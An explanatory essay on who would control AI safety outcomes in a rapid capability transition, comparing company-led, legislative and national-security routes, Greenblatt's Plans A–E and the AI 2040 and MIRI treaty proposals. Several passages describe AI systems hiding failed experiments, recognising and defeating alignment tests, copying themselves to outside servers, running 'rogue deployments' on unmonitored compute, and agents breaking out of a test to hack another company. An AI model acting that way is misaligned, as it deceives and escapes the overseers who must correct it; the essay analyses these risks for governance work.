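# Who would control safety outcomes in a rapid AI capability transition: companies, campaigns or governments

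## What a rapid AI capability transition is, and who could act during one

A rapid AI capability transition is a period of months, or at most a year or two, in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Writers on AI safety also call it a fast takeoff. No such transition has happened. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines than people can, and so leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts that Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

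The route to a rapid transition that now gets the most attention is automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are working toward it. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a White House memorandum on national security and the EU's AI Act both identify it as a concern. If the developers succeed, many decisions about safety could be made in a short time, and it is not obvious who would make them.

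### How AI research could feed on itself

Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, running the machines and monitoring training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developer Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that people still mostly decide what is worth trying.

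In the feedback loop, better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, because a company can run many copies of them and each copy works fast. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier developers now employ.

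Older technologies had loops like this too. Better computer chips ran better chip-design software, but people still did most of the designing, so faster tools sped up only a small part of the work. In automated AI R&D, each advance would speed up a growing share of the work. Each cycle could also be short, because much of it needs only software. An improved model can start work on its successor almost at once, on chips the company already owns, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first.

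Whether the loop accelerates or slows depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. Suppose, hypothetically, that a round of research doubles the automated workforce, and the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. The doubled workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time, and if the pattern holds, progress accelerates. If the next doubling instead needs three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows even though the workforce has grown. Chan and colleagues express this balance as *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates while *r* is above 1, keeps the same pace when *r* is exactly 1, and slows when *r* is below 1. Existing estimates of *r* rest on limited data and simplified models, and they describe a world in which AI already does all of the research.

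Other things could get in the way:

- Experiments use computing power, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, a loop driven by software alone probably cannot take off. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say whether they must.
- Some tasks may resist automation, and then they set the pace for everything else. Anthropic has met a mild form of this, with its AI systems producing code faster than its staff can review it.
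- Training a large model takes months. Developers can shorten the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, though how far that goes is unclear.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field still divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Automated AI R&D is therefore not the same as a rapid transition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI repeatedly building better AI, even if the gains only speed progress up by some multiple or soon stop.

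### Why it could happen inside the companies

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gives this example and two reasons why companies might keep their best systems to themselves for longer. First, AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive labor, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company if it is used internally than if it is sold. Second, releasing a model lets competitors use it too. Developers currently make money by selling access and race to release their models, but Stix and colleagues think this could reverse quickly.

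A model in internal use may also run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. It might be able to change its successor's code and training data, or the tools that staff use to oversee it. The report says this is partly guesswork, since companies publish little about their internal systems.

Public scrutiny does some good when a released product misbehaves, because people complain and the company often fixes it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal deployment is "upstream" of public release and the scrutiny that follows. What a company does with its best model today affects which products exist later, and how soon. Outsiders who watch only the products miss the company's earlier decisions that shaped them.

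### What could go wrong, and what would buy time

Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a model might learn to hide its failures because doing so earns it better ratings. Developers of an ordinary product can fix such a defect in the next version, but in automated AI R&D the defective model helps build that version. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. It also says that models that are aligned well enough, and good enough at research, might find solutions people have missed.

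Every developer's alignment team, which tries to make its models pursue intended goals and tests whether they do, has to work out which of these is happening. A typical test gives a model a chance to cheat when it seems that nobody is watching, but a capable model may recognize the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI, told 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that he most fears hidden failures, which are discovered only when it is too late to correct them. He also expects developers to have to stop and redo work several times, in which case safety will take time as well as skill.

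A developer gets that time from its lead over its nearest rival. If it is three months ahead, it can spend up to three months on extra safety work before the rival overtakes it. Once AI speeds up research, a delay of the same length means giving up more progress, so it would be hardest to accept when it is most useful.

Some companies have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance the safeguards they would require when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until reliable blocks against that use are in place.

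Time can also come from political will, the readiness of those in power to make large sacrifices to reduce a risk. A government would show political will if it capped the computing power companies can use for AI research and accepted slower economic growth as a result. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety plans by how much political will they need.

Many people expect a warning shot to create political will. In the usual sense, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that changes what the public or officials will support. An example would be an AI agent shutting down a city's hospitals for a day, after which lawmakers backed rules they had opposed the week before. The wiki of AI Impacts, a research group, records a stricter definition that requires an actual global catastrophe, and notes that some writers use the phrase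 for any event that raises concern. Because the usual definition includes the political effect, it makes "warning shots lead to regulation" true by definition. Whether a frightening incident would have that effect is a separate question, and *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticizes the hope that disasters will win the argument for safety advocates by themselves.

### Who holds which lever

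Company leaders decide when to start a training run, how much computing power to give safety research, whether to use a model inside the company, and whether to release it. They can also pause development without anyone's permission.

Alignment teams test models and advise company leaders, which gives them influence over what the leaders know. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, illustrates the limits of that influence. The safety team at a company called OpenBrain finds that its new model could probably copy itself onto outside servers and evade detection. The executives withhold the model from the public but keep using it for AI research.

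Other employees can refuse to do the work, leave, or disclose what they have seen. Refusing or leaving puts pressure on the company only while it needs those people, and automating AI R&D is meant to reduce that need. Disclosure can work even if the company no longer needs them, as long as someone inside still understands what is happening.

Campaigns work at one remove. They cannot stop a training run, but they can change what politicians will support, and politicians can stop one.

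Legislatures can pass laws that bind every developer in their jurisdiction, including those that would not adopt safety measures voluntarily. Chan and colleagues list measures that lawmakers could consider, including mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, outside auditors, and safety conditions that a company must meet before it scales up. They want these measures prepared in advance because they expect progress in an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking.

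National security bodies can order a company to withhold a model, requisition its computing power, or classify its research so that only people with a security clearance have access. In the United States, these bodies are chiefly the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, along with the Commerce Department for export controls. A government can also increase its control over a company without taking ownership, through contracts, orders, licenses and oversight. This is called soft nationalization, and a defense contract that let officials decide who may use a company's best model would be a step toward it. In 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. An Anthropic researcher warned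 of possible human extinction that year, as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Foreign governments can also act by joining an agreement to slow down or by threatening to sabotage a rival's project. Barnett and Scher (2025) examine the threat of sabotage in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

### Being able to act, acting, and making things safer

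People arguing about who would control the outcome tend to conflate three questions that can have very different answers: who can act, who will act, and whose action would make the outcome safer.

Anthropic says that a single AI developer could pause immediately. It expects that it would itself slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It thinks a lone pause would accomplish much less, because the main effect would be to change who is in front.

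In *AI 2027*, for example, a staffer gives the president a memo whose options go as far as nationalizing OpenBrain. Although he could do far more, he puts off any major step and adds some security requirements to the company's defense contract. The requirements are aimed at preventing theft of the model and don't address whether it is aligned.

Full control would not guarantee safety either. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as a likely result of the current path. They grant that a US national project could impose safeguards centrally, but they still rate its risk of losing control of AI as high, partly because the project would be racing other countries. Chan and colleagues also worry that a government could misuse a power to slow AI research by holding back every company except a favored one.

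Some people who seem to disagree are answering different questions, one about what would make a transition safer and the other about who will make the important decisions. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that companies under competitive pressure do not adopt even basic safety practices, so enforcement has to come from outside. Someone can agree with this and still predict that company leaders will make the important decisions, because the outside enforcement will never come.

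### Three positions

The first position is that companies would decide safety outcomes. They would make the important choices quickly and during internal deployment, before outsiders knew enough to intervene, so the result would depend on how company leaders used their lead and whether they listened to their staff.

The second position is that campaigns and legislation would decide safety outcomes. On this view, competition stops companies from accepting costly safeguards on their own, so safety depends on binding rules, and politicians will pass those rules in time only if the public pushes them to.

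According to the third, national security bodies will take control, because no government will leave a technology of such military value in private hands once it understands what the technology can do. Safety would then depend on whether presidents and security officials see misalignment as a threat in its own right or focus only on spies and foreign rivals.

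## The case that companies decide

People who think companies would decide how safely a rapid transition goes tend to argue in four steps:

1. Frontier developers hold the models, the computing power and most of the people who understand them.
2. The most important decisions would come within weeks of one another.
3. Outsiders would learn about those decisions late, because the models would still be in internal use.
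4. Safety therefore depends mostly on what the leading company does with its lead.

Suppose a company's newest model does most of the company's research, and on a Monday the alignment team finds that the model has been hiding failed experiments. The company's leaders can take it offline and lose a month, or keep it running under closer watch while it builds its successor. Their nearest rival is two months behind, so they want to decide by Friday. No legislature could hold a hearing that quickly, even if someone told it about the problem, and the successor might already exist by the time a hearing took place.

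### Why the choices would fall to companies

Jade Leung, an AI governance researcher, made an early version of this case in a 2018 talk, arguing that AI companies were better placed than governments to lead AI governance, at least at first. Laws are written for a technology as it is at the time, so they soon go out of date when it changes quickly. Governments also lack the expertise to judge where AI is heading, and she expected them either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little too late. Companies have the experts and see their own results as they come in. They are also used to working across national borders, beyond which a state mostly has no authority.

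Leung was talking about who should shape the rules over years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, applies a similar argument to a fast takeoff. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) He compares a fast takeoff to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field have to use their own judgment because nobody can direct a battle by issuing regulations. The faster AI advances, he argues, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the people who hold the key positions at the time.

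The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that holds a model may not be free to use it as it likes. Bostrom points out that the US government has a great deal of control over defense contractors it doesn't own. It is their main customer, it places its own employees in their plants, and it can use the Defense Production Act to make them disclose their capabilities and put government orders first. It could treat AI companies the same way, but only if officials knew what to ask for and asked in time. The case that companies decide therefore depends mainly on speed and secrecy. It is much weaker if the transition takes two years instead of two months, or if companies have to report on their internal models during it.

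Laws passed beforehand could also constrain companies during a rapid transition. Bostrom claims only that governance would fall behind if it relied entirely on traditional regulation. Lawmakers could, for example, ban companies from using a model to build its successor if the model has failed a safety test. Company leaders would still make quick decisions, but they would have fewer options.

### How a careful company could spend its lead

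Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. At first, its models speed up research but are not capable of doing catastrophic damage on their own. The company keeps developing them at full speed, and its alignment team uses the time to build monitoring tools and work out which tests it will need.

Later, the models become capable enough that hidden misalignment could be disastrous. They also become very useful for safety research, so the company puts thousands of copies to work on it and watches them closely. Once the models can take over both AI research and safety research from people, the company stops making them more capable. It then spends most of its lead, perhaps five of the six months, finding out whether it can trust them with that work. If it can, it hands them the job of building and aligning later models. It keeps the last month in reserve because the models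 will also need time to work carefully.

The company waits this long because a month of delay becomes more valuable as AI speeds up safety research. A one-month pause produces two months' worth of research if AI doubles the output of safety researchers, and ten months' worth if AI later multiplies their output by ten. The company can use each month of its lead only once, so it saves most of them for later.

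Waiting to slow down is also risky, because more capable models are running before anyone has thoroughly checked them. A company should stop sooner if it doubts it can contain such models, or if its security is poor and its rivals advance mainly by stealing its work. In the second case, the company would give up little by slowing down, because those rivals would slow down too.

The handover could also go wrong. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Greenblatt describes a company that has handed work to an AI system and is still trying to oversee it. The AI starts what he calls a "rogue deployment", using some of the company's computing power for activity that nobody monitors.

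A company that can't make the handover safe could still use its models to demonstrate the danger to governments and to build tools for checking whether other developers are complying with a slowdown. If that persuaded a government to slow all developers down, the company would have years instead of months to make the handover safe. It could also pause, let its rivals overtake it, and give them whatever safety methods it had found. Most executives would hate to do this, and the rivals might ignore the methods.

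A real company would probably be less orderly than this. Its leaders might scale up too fast and insist that people were still in charge long after those people had lost track of the work. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by a member of Apollo Research, describes it as plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027, and expresses concern about the lack of detailed public plans.

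The company might also have almost no lead. If the top two developers were a week apart, companies would still make all the decisions, but no company's leader could make the outcome much safer alone. The fourth step of the argument holds only if a company has a lead of months and is willing to use it.

### Whether modest efforts could be enough

Some people are hopeful about companies because they think the first AI systems at around human level might be fairly easy to align. If a model rarely succeeds in deceiving the people who grade it during training, it may learn to do what they want. In that case, a modest improvement in how companies check their models' work could determine whether the models are safe.

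Imperfect security could help in a similar way. A determined government might still steal a model, but if the theft took six months, the company would keep six months of its lead.

Even vague voluntary standards might do some good. Suppose several leading companies promise not to scale up any model that could copy itself onto outside servers until they have shown they can secure it. They could find ways around the promise, for example by hiring a lenient auditor. But breaking it would bring bad press and upset their staff, and a company that refused to sign might find it harder to recruit. A government that later wanted to regulate could use the standard as a starting point.

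On this view, better training, better security and a weak standard each reduce the risk somewhat, even if the others fail, so a company doesn't need every step of its plan to work.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that a developer doesn't need to know how to align a model on the first attempt, as long as it can detect and fix misalignment. The strategy works only for misalignment that the company's tests can find, so a model that recognizes the tests could defeat it.

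Even if modest efforts were enough, companies would have to make them. Leung thought self-interest could lead them to do so. Badly designed regulation is expensive, so a company has reason to act responsibly before a government regulates it. A company can also lose customers and employees if the public is angry with it, and it needs a functioning society to sell to.

One of Leung's examples comes from biotechnology. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening customers' orders for malicious uses, and by her account this became US policy a couple of years later. But *The current bottleneck is political will* notes that screening still wasn't mandatory in the United States in 2026. Careful companies had shown that screening was feasible, but a careless one could still skip it. Leung acknowledged that some companies care a lot about safety and ethics while others don't and "can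 get away with it". She also said that companies couldn't do the job alone, because they can't pass laws and outsiders are often better at checking compliance.

The record of AI companies so far doesn't help this case much. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites ratings by the organization SaferAI, in which the top company, Anthropic, scores 35%. A company could score 59% just by copying the best practices already in use at its rivals.

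The same post quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to think that solving misalignment would require a brilliant new insight. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to carry out. If he is right about both, a great deal depends on what companies choose to do, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to them.

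### Private companies under government rules

Bostrom would rather have companies develop AGI than have a government take over the work. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to investors around the world. The companies adopt stronger corporate governance, such as a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight. The host government sets safety standards and can block a product or halt development of more advanced models until a company meets those standards. It also promises not to nationalize the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them.

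Bostrom hopes that wide ownership would protect this arrangement. Powerful shareholders in many countries would lose money if a government seized the company, so they would have a reason to oppose a seizure. Foreign rivals would also have something to gain from a US company's success. Bostrom doesn't expect this to make China give up its own projects, but he thinks it might reduce their urgency or scale.

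He also argues that private development could be fairer than a US national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership and influence. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.96 for a US project, even if every American had an equal share, and about 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, so both are extremely unequal. The comparison concerns who benefits from AGI, so it is little evidence of whether the companies would build it safely.

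His argument about speed bears more directly on safety. He suggests that because regulators could not keep up with a fast takeoff, effective oversight may need an unusually close connection between company and state. Company leaders might meet regularly with a government task force, or officials might work inside the company. At the extreme, the company and the government could form a public-private partnership.

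Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one AGI company or several. A government could favor a single company by subsidizing it, letting it buy its competitors and restricting their access to chips. That company would then have more time to spend on safety, but much of that time would result from the government's help. His paper makes a stronger case for private ownership than for leaving safety decisions to the owners.

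### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has quantified the case for working on companies. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* also includes a Plan E, for a world in which hardly anyone is trying to reduce that risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
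| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead time |
| C | The leading company | The company's own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with minimal support from the institution | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Under Plan C, a careful company has a six-month lead. Under Plan D, the company's leaders won't slow down, so a team of perhaps ten people tries to get useful safety research out of the models and prepare for a plausibly safe handover. Under Plan E, the main task is to increase political will.

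Greenblatt estimates the risk that AI systems seize control from people at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his estimate as about 45% for Plan D, which it describes as roughly today's world. Greenblatt concludes that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

The overall risk implied by such estimates is the risk under each plan multiplied by the chance of ending up in that plan, added up across the plans. As an illustration, if Plan A had a 10% chance, Plan D 60% and Plan E 30%, leaving out B and C for simplicity, the overall risk would be 0.7% + 27% + 22.5%, or about 50%.

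Suppose someone's work shifts 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan D. The overall risk falls by 3 points, because risk is 30 points lower under Plan D. Shifting 10 points from Plan D to Plan A instead lowers the overall risk by 3.8 points.

Going from Plan E to Plan D, the small team, gives a 30-point reduction. Going from Plan D to Plan A, the international agreement, gives only slightly more, 38 points, and takes three moves that average just under 13 points each. Those three moves may not be equal, but on these numbers the first serious effort inside a company does a lot of good.

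Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, his 2026 estimates of the risk were about 19% under Plan A and still 45% under Plan D. Moving from D to A would therefore remove 26 percentage points of risk instead of 38. If his 75% for Plan E still holds, going from almost no effort to a small team would reduce the risk more than going from a small team to an international agreement.

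These figures are one researcher's judgments, and nobody has data on how often AI systems take over under different levels of political will. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025. That is a good reason to take his views on AI progress seriously, but it doesn't show that he can estimate the risk of takeover, because nobody has been able to check such estimates against events. His estimate for Plan A more than doubled in less than a year. The figures are too uncertain to support conclusions that depend on the difference between 26 and 30 points.

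### Whether low risk under Plan A favors companies or governments

Greenblatt's original estimates could support the opposite of his conclusion. If an international agreement would cut the risk from 45% to 7%, getting one seems worth a great deal of effort.

The estimates alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on how much difference the effort would make. On the original numbers, shifting a percentage point of probability from D to A does about 1.3 times as much good as shifting one from E to D. Working inside a company therefore does more good if the same effort could shift more than about 1.3 times as much probability from E to D. On the revised numbers, company work does more good even if it shifts slightly less probability.

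Greenblatt's side can argue that company work is much more tractable. A few capable people can join an alignment team next month without a new law or a majority of voters, whereas Plan A needs rival governments to make an agreement and keep it. Greenblatt helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built on a US–China deal, and its publishers call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

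*The current bottleneck is political will* replies that this argument treats political will as fixed, when advocates can increase it. Its author runs a think tank that does such advocacy and invites readers to discount the reply accordingly. It is still a good reply, because a forecast that governments won't act depends partly on how many people are trying to persuade them. If everyone who believed the forecast went to work at a company instead, it would be more likely to come true. Advocates also don't have to achieve Plan A to help. If the US government secured an extra year, that would already move the world from Plan C to Plan B.

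Still, the tractability argument leaves out that much of the companies' work would be useful under any of the plans. A better test for hidden misalignment would help a ten-person team under Plan D and an international project under Plan A. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that deciding how to use a slowdown would take very detailed technical analysis and close access to the models. It argues that a regulator sealed off from the companies would probably lack the expertise, and that a mix of outside auditors and companies testing one another's systems would be better. So even if governments were in charge, people who know the models well would do much of the safety work.

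Companies also depend on governments. A company's alignment team may have an excellent test that takes three months to run when the company is only three weeks ahead of its competitors. Its leaders can't allow the full three months without falling behind, but a government could make that time available by slowing every developer down.

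## The case that campaigns and legislation can decide

A legislature can't keep up with a transition that lasts a few months, so people who put their hopes in campaigns and legislation look for ways to avoid having to keep up. They have three:

1. Lawmakers can pass rules beforehand that take effect when AI reaches a certain capability.
2. Advocates can draft bills now, ready for the days after a warning shot.
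3. A campaign can win a slowdown, so that there is no fast transition to keep up with.

### Rules that wait for a capability

Congress could pass a law that applies only once a company's models can do most of its research. From then on, the company would have to let outside auditors in, and it could not train a successor until they had tested the current model for hidden misalignment. Congress could spend two years on the wording, because no further vote would be needed when the transition starts. An official would only have to decide whether the company had reached the threshold. But the official would depend on the company's own reports, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to report late.

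Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues against regulating AI yet, although he thinks some form of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) will very likely arrive within 20 years. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, he says that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". A rule triggered by a dangerous capability partly answers his objection, because it places little burden on companies until that capability exists. But lawmakers still have to guess what the capability will look like. To limit the damage from wrong guesses, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes measures that have small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D proves unlikely. Some of them would help the government and the public see how far that automation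 has gone.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Congress could pass some useful rules even against the president's wishes. He was speaking after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and he doubts strong AI rules could get that many at today's level of concern. But nobody in Congress wants China to steal American models, so a law might forbid companies to train more powerful models until they fix their security. Members could also attach measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defense bill, and make company staff testify under oath.

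Wiblin doesn't think this would be enough. At a minimum, he wants the race to slow while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work.

### Bills for the week after a disaster

Wiblin thinks getting a slowdown past a hostile president will probably take another shock. By late 2026, he thought two events had done the most to build support in Congress. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Later, Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction, resigned. Wiblin guesses the next event would have to be at least as shocking. It might be a similar hack that interrupts services ordinary people use, or a hack by an AI that is clearly seeking power over the long term. At worst, it might be an AI that people can't fully shut down, or a pandemic that AI caused.

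Wiblin expects the politics to be very different after a severe incident. Until now, people writing AI rules have tried to interfere with companies as little as possible. After such an incident, the public might be angry enough to want interference for its own sake. The typical legislator involved would know much less about AI than those who work on it today. Politicians would also need a simple message to explain to a frightened public why their plan would work, and he guesses it would be "ban superintelligence".

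These changes would make a strong law easier to pass, but writing it well would be harder because an angry Congress with many members new to the subject is unlikely to work out in a week how to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. Wiblin therefore wants some people to draft excellent legislation now, since willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater. A prepared bill could specify which data centers must stop, who can let them restart, and when the emergency powers expire.

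The Patriot Act is a mixed precedent for this. Congress passed it within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought for years. Lawmakers can move fast when a text is ready, but safety advocates won't be the only people with one. Even a bill drafted slowly can become a bad law if lawmakers have no time to debate it. An expiry date would help, since it would force Congress to review the law after the urgency had passed.

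A worse problem is that the shock may come too late. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues have run about 100 war games, in which participants play out a possible future. In these games, the US and China quite often agree to shut AI down worldwide, but usually after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. He still finds this somewhat encouraging, because it suggests options nobody considers today can suddenly become available.

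Having a bill ready shortens the delay between a warning shot and a new law, but it can't make the warning shot come sooner, and hidden misalignment might give no warning at all. Drafting bills in advance is therefore more useful against failures that show early, such as a clumsy escape or a hack that people notice.

### Plan A, step by step

Winning a slowdown before the transition starts would avoid this problem, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes in detail what to do with one. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal would work:

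1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can check that they go to licensed customers.
2. They locate the existing chips. The largest data centers use the output of entire power plants, which makes them hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the other chips. The project expects to find 98.5% of them.
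3. They move the chips into licensed data centers, where each country can monitor what the other is doing.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together, at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s, they hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centers and put them to work on alignment.
6. Once they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, around 2040 in the scenario, they let them go further. If alignment takes longer, the ceiling can stay where it is.

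Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though they would not have to release the models themselves. Kokotajlo calls this total research transparency. It would let outsiders spot a dangerous practice at once, whereas monthly inspections would give a company a month to cheat between visits.

The deal can work without trust, but only if the hidden 1.5% of chips is too few to matter. Kokotajlo argues that a secret effort and a large open one face the same technical obstacles. If a secret effort could reach superintelligence in two years on a tiny share of the chips, today's companies could do it in a few months with what they have, and a deal would be even more urgent. If progress needs huge amounts of computing power, the secret effort will be slow. Kokotajlo's project estimates that it would take more than a decade.

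This is also why the slowdown lasts about ten years rather than fifty. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so hidden projects become more dangerous. International agreements also tend to collapse. Alexander's examples are New START, a nuclear arms treaty that Russia and the US stopped observing fully in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which by his account barely lasted two years.

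If this deal collapsed, both countries would restart the race with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo imagines them a year from superintelligence when they sign and only a month from it when the deal falls apart. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the data centers the other had built since signing. Chips could stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Alternatively, the US could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's with less risk of starting a war.

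Monitoring needs the most preparation. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. Nobody could do that during a transition lasting months. In the scenario, the two governments get around this by rushing into a crude stopgap deal and improving it later, as *total research transparency would be nice* explains.

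### What Plan A leaves open

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten until Xi gives in. Countries sign agreements partly to avoid such confrontations, and they might hesitate to give a rival the power to cripple their economy if a shouting match is the only safeguard.

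The critique also compares the threat to destroy data centers with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but there is no equivalent signal for a dangerous AI project, only experts who disagree. A country might also use the threat in a dispute unrelated to AI. One of Plan A's authors replied that anyone with a better structure was welcome to propose it, and that even a loose deal would be better than none. That reply fairly addresses whether the deal would be good, but the critic mainly doubts that anyone would sign it.

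Another objection is about privacy, because governments could monitor most of what people do with AI when nearly all business and politics might run through it. The author replied that the alternatives would be worse, because fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of what they did.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5–20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

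### Whether the US could go first

A few weeks after publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo said the US should regulate AI at home first and then, if China races ahead recklessly, press it for a deal. Plan A assumes the US won't regulate AI until China does too. He changed his mind because many Americans already want heavy regulation whatever other countries do.

He tentatively suggests requiring frontier developers to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that they now use about half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Officials could enforce it without much expertise, because they would only need to know roughly what each data center was doing.

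Kokotajlo argues that slowing the US would slow China as well, because much of China's progress comes from copying American work, openly or by spying. This is his answer to the usual objection that slowing one country hands the lead to another. For example, if the US were eight months ahead and halved its pace while China continued at full speed, the gap would close by half a month every month, and China would catch up after 16 months. If China also slowed to three quarters of its pace because it had less to copy, the gap would close half as fast, and catching up would take 32 months.

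That much time would be useful, but the estimates hold only if neither country's progress suddenly accelerates. If China automated its AI research while the US was holding back, the US lead could disappear much sooner. A US slowdown is therefore a reasonable first step, but not a good substitute for a deal.

### A halt instead of a slowdown

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think even Plan A's pace would be too fast. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people keep using today's models. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so they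 want the US and China to lead a coalition that enforces the halt worldwide.

| | Plan A | The MIRI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reach superintelligence slowly, around 2040 | Prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, possibly for decades |
| Training | Allowed under a ceiling that rises over time | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, with approval and monitoring from 10²² |
| Research | Developers publish it | A ban on research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification |
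| Chips | Nearly all in licensed data centers | No more than 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites |

An operation here is a single calculation, and the limits apply to the total for a training run. They are strict enough that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

The two plans differ most over research. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, so a limit on training weakens every year if research continues. Scher and colleagues would have governments ban the relevant research and enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. That would keep dangerous methods scarce, but governments would have to police what scientists study. Plan A's openness would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also give anyone who cheats the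 latest methods.

Which plan is better depends largely on how hard alignment is. If expert-level AIs under guard can solve it within a decade, Plan A produces a solution before the deal is likely to fail. If they can't, or if they only pretend to help, a decade of working with them will bring the world closer to superintelligence without solving alignment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

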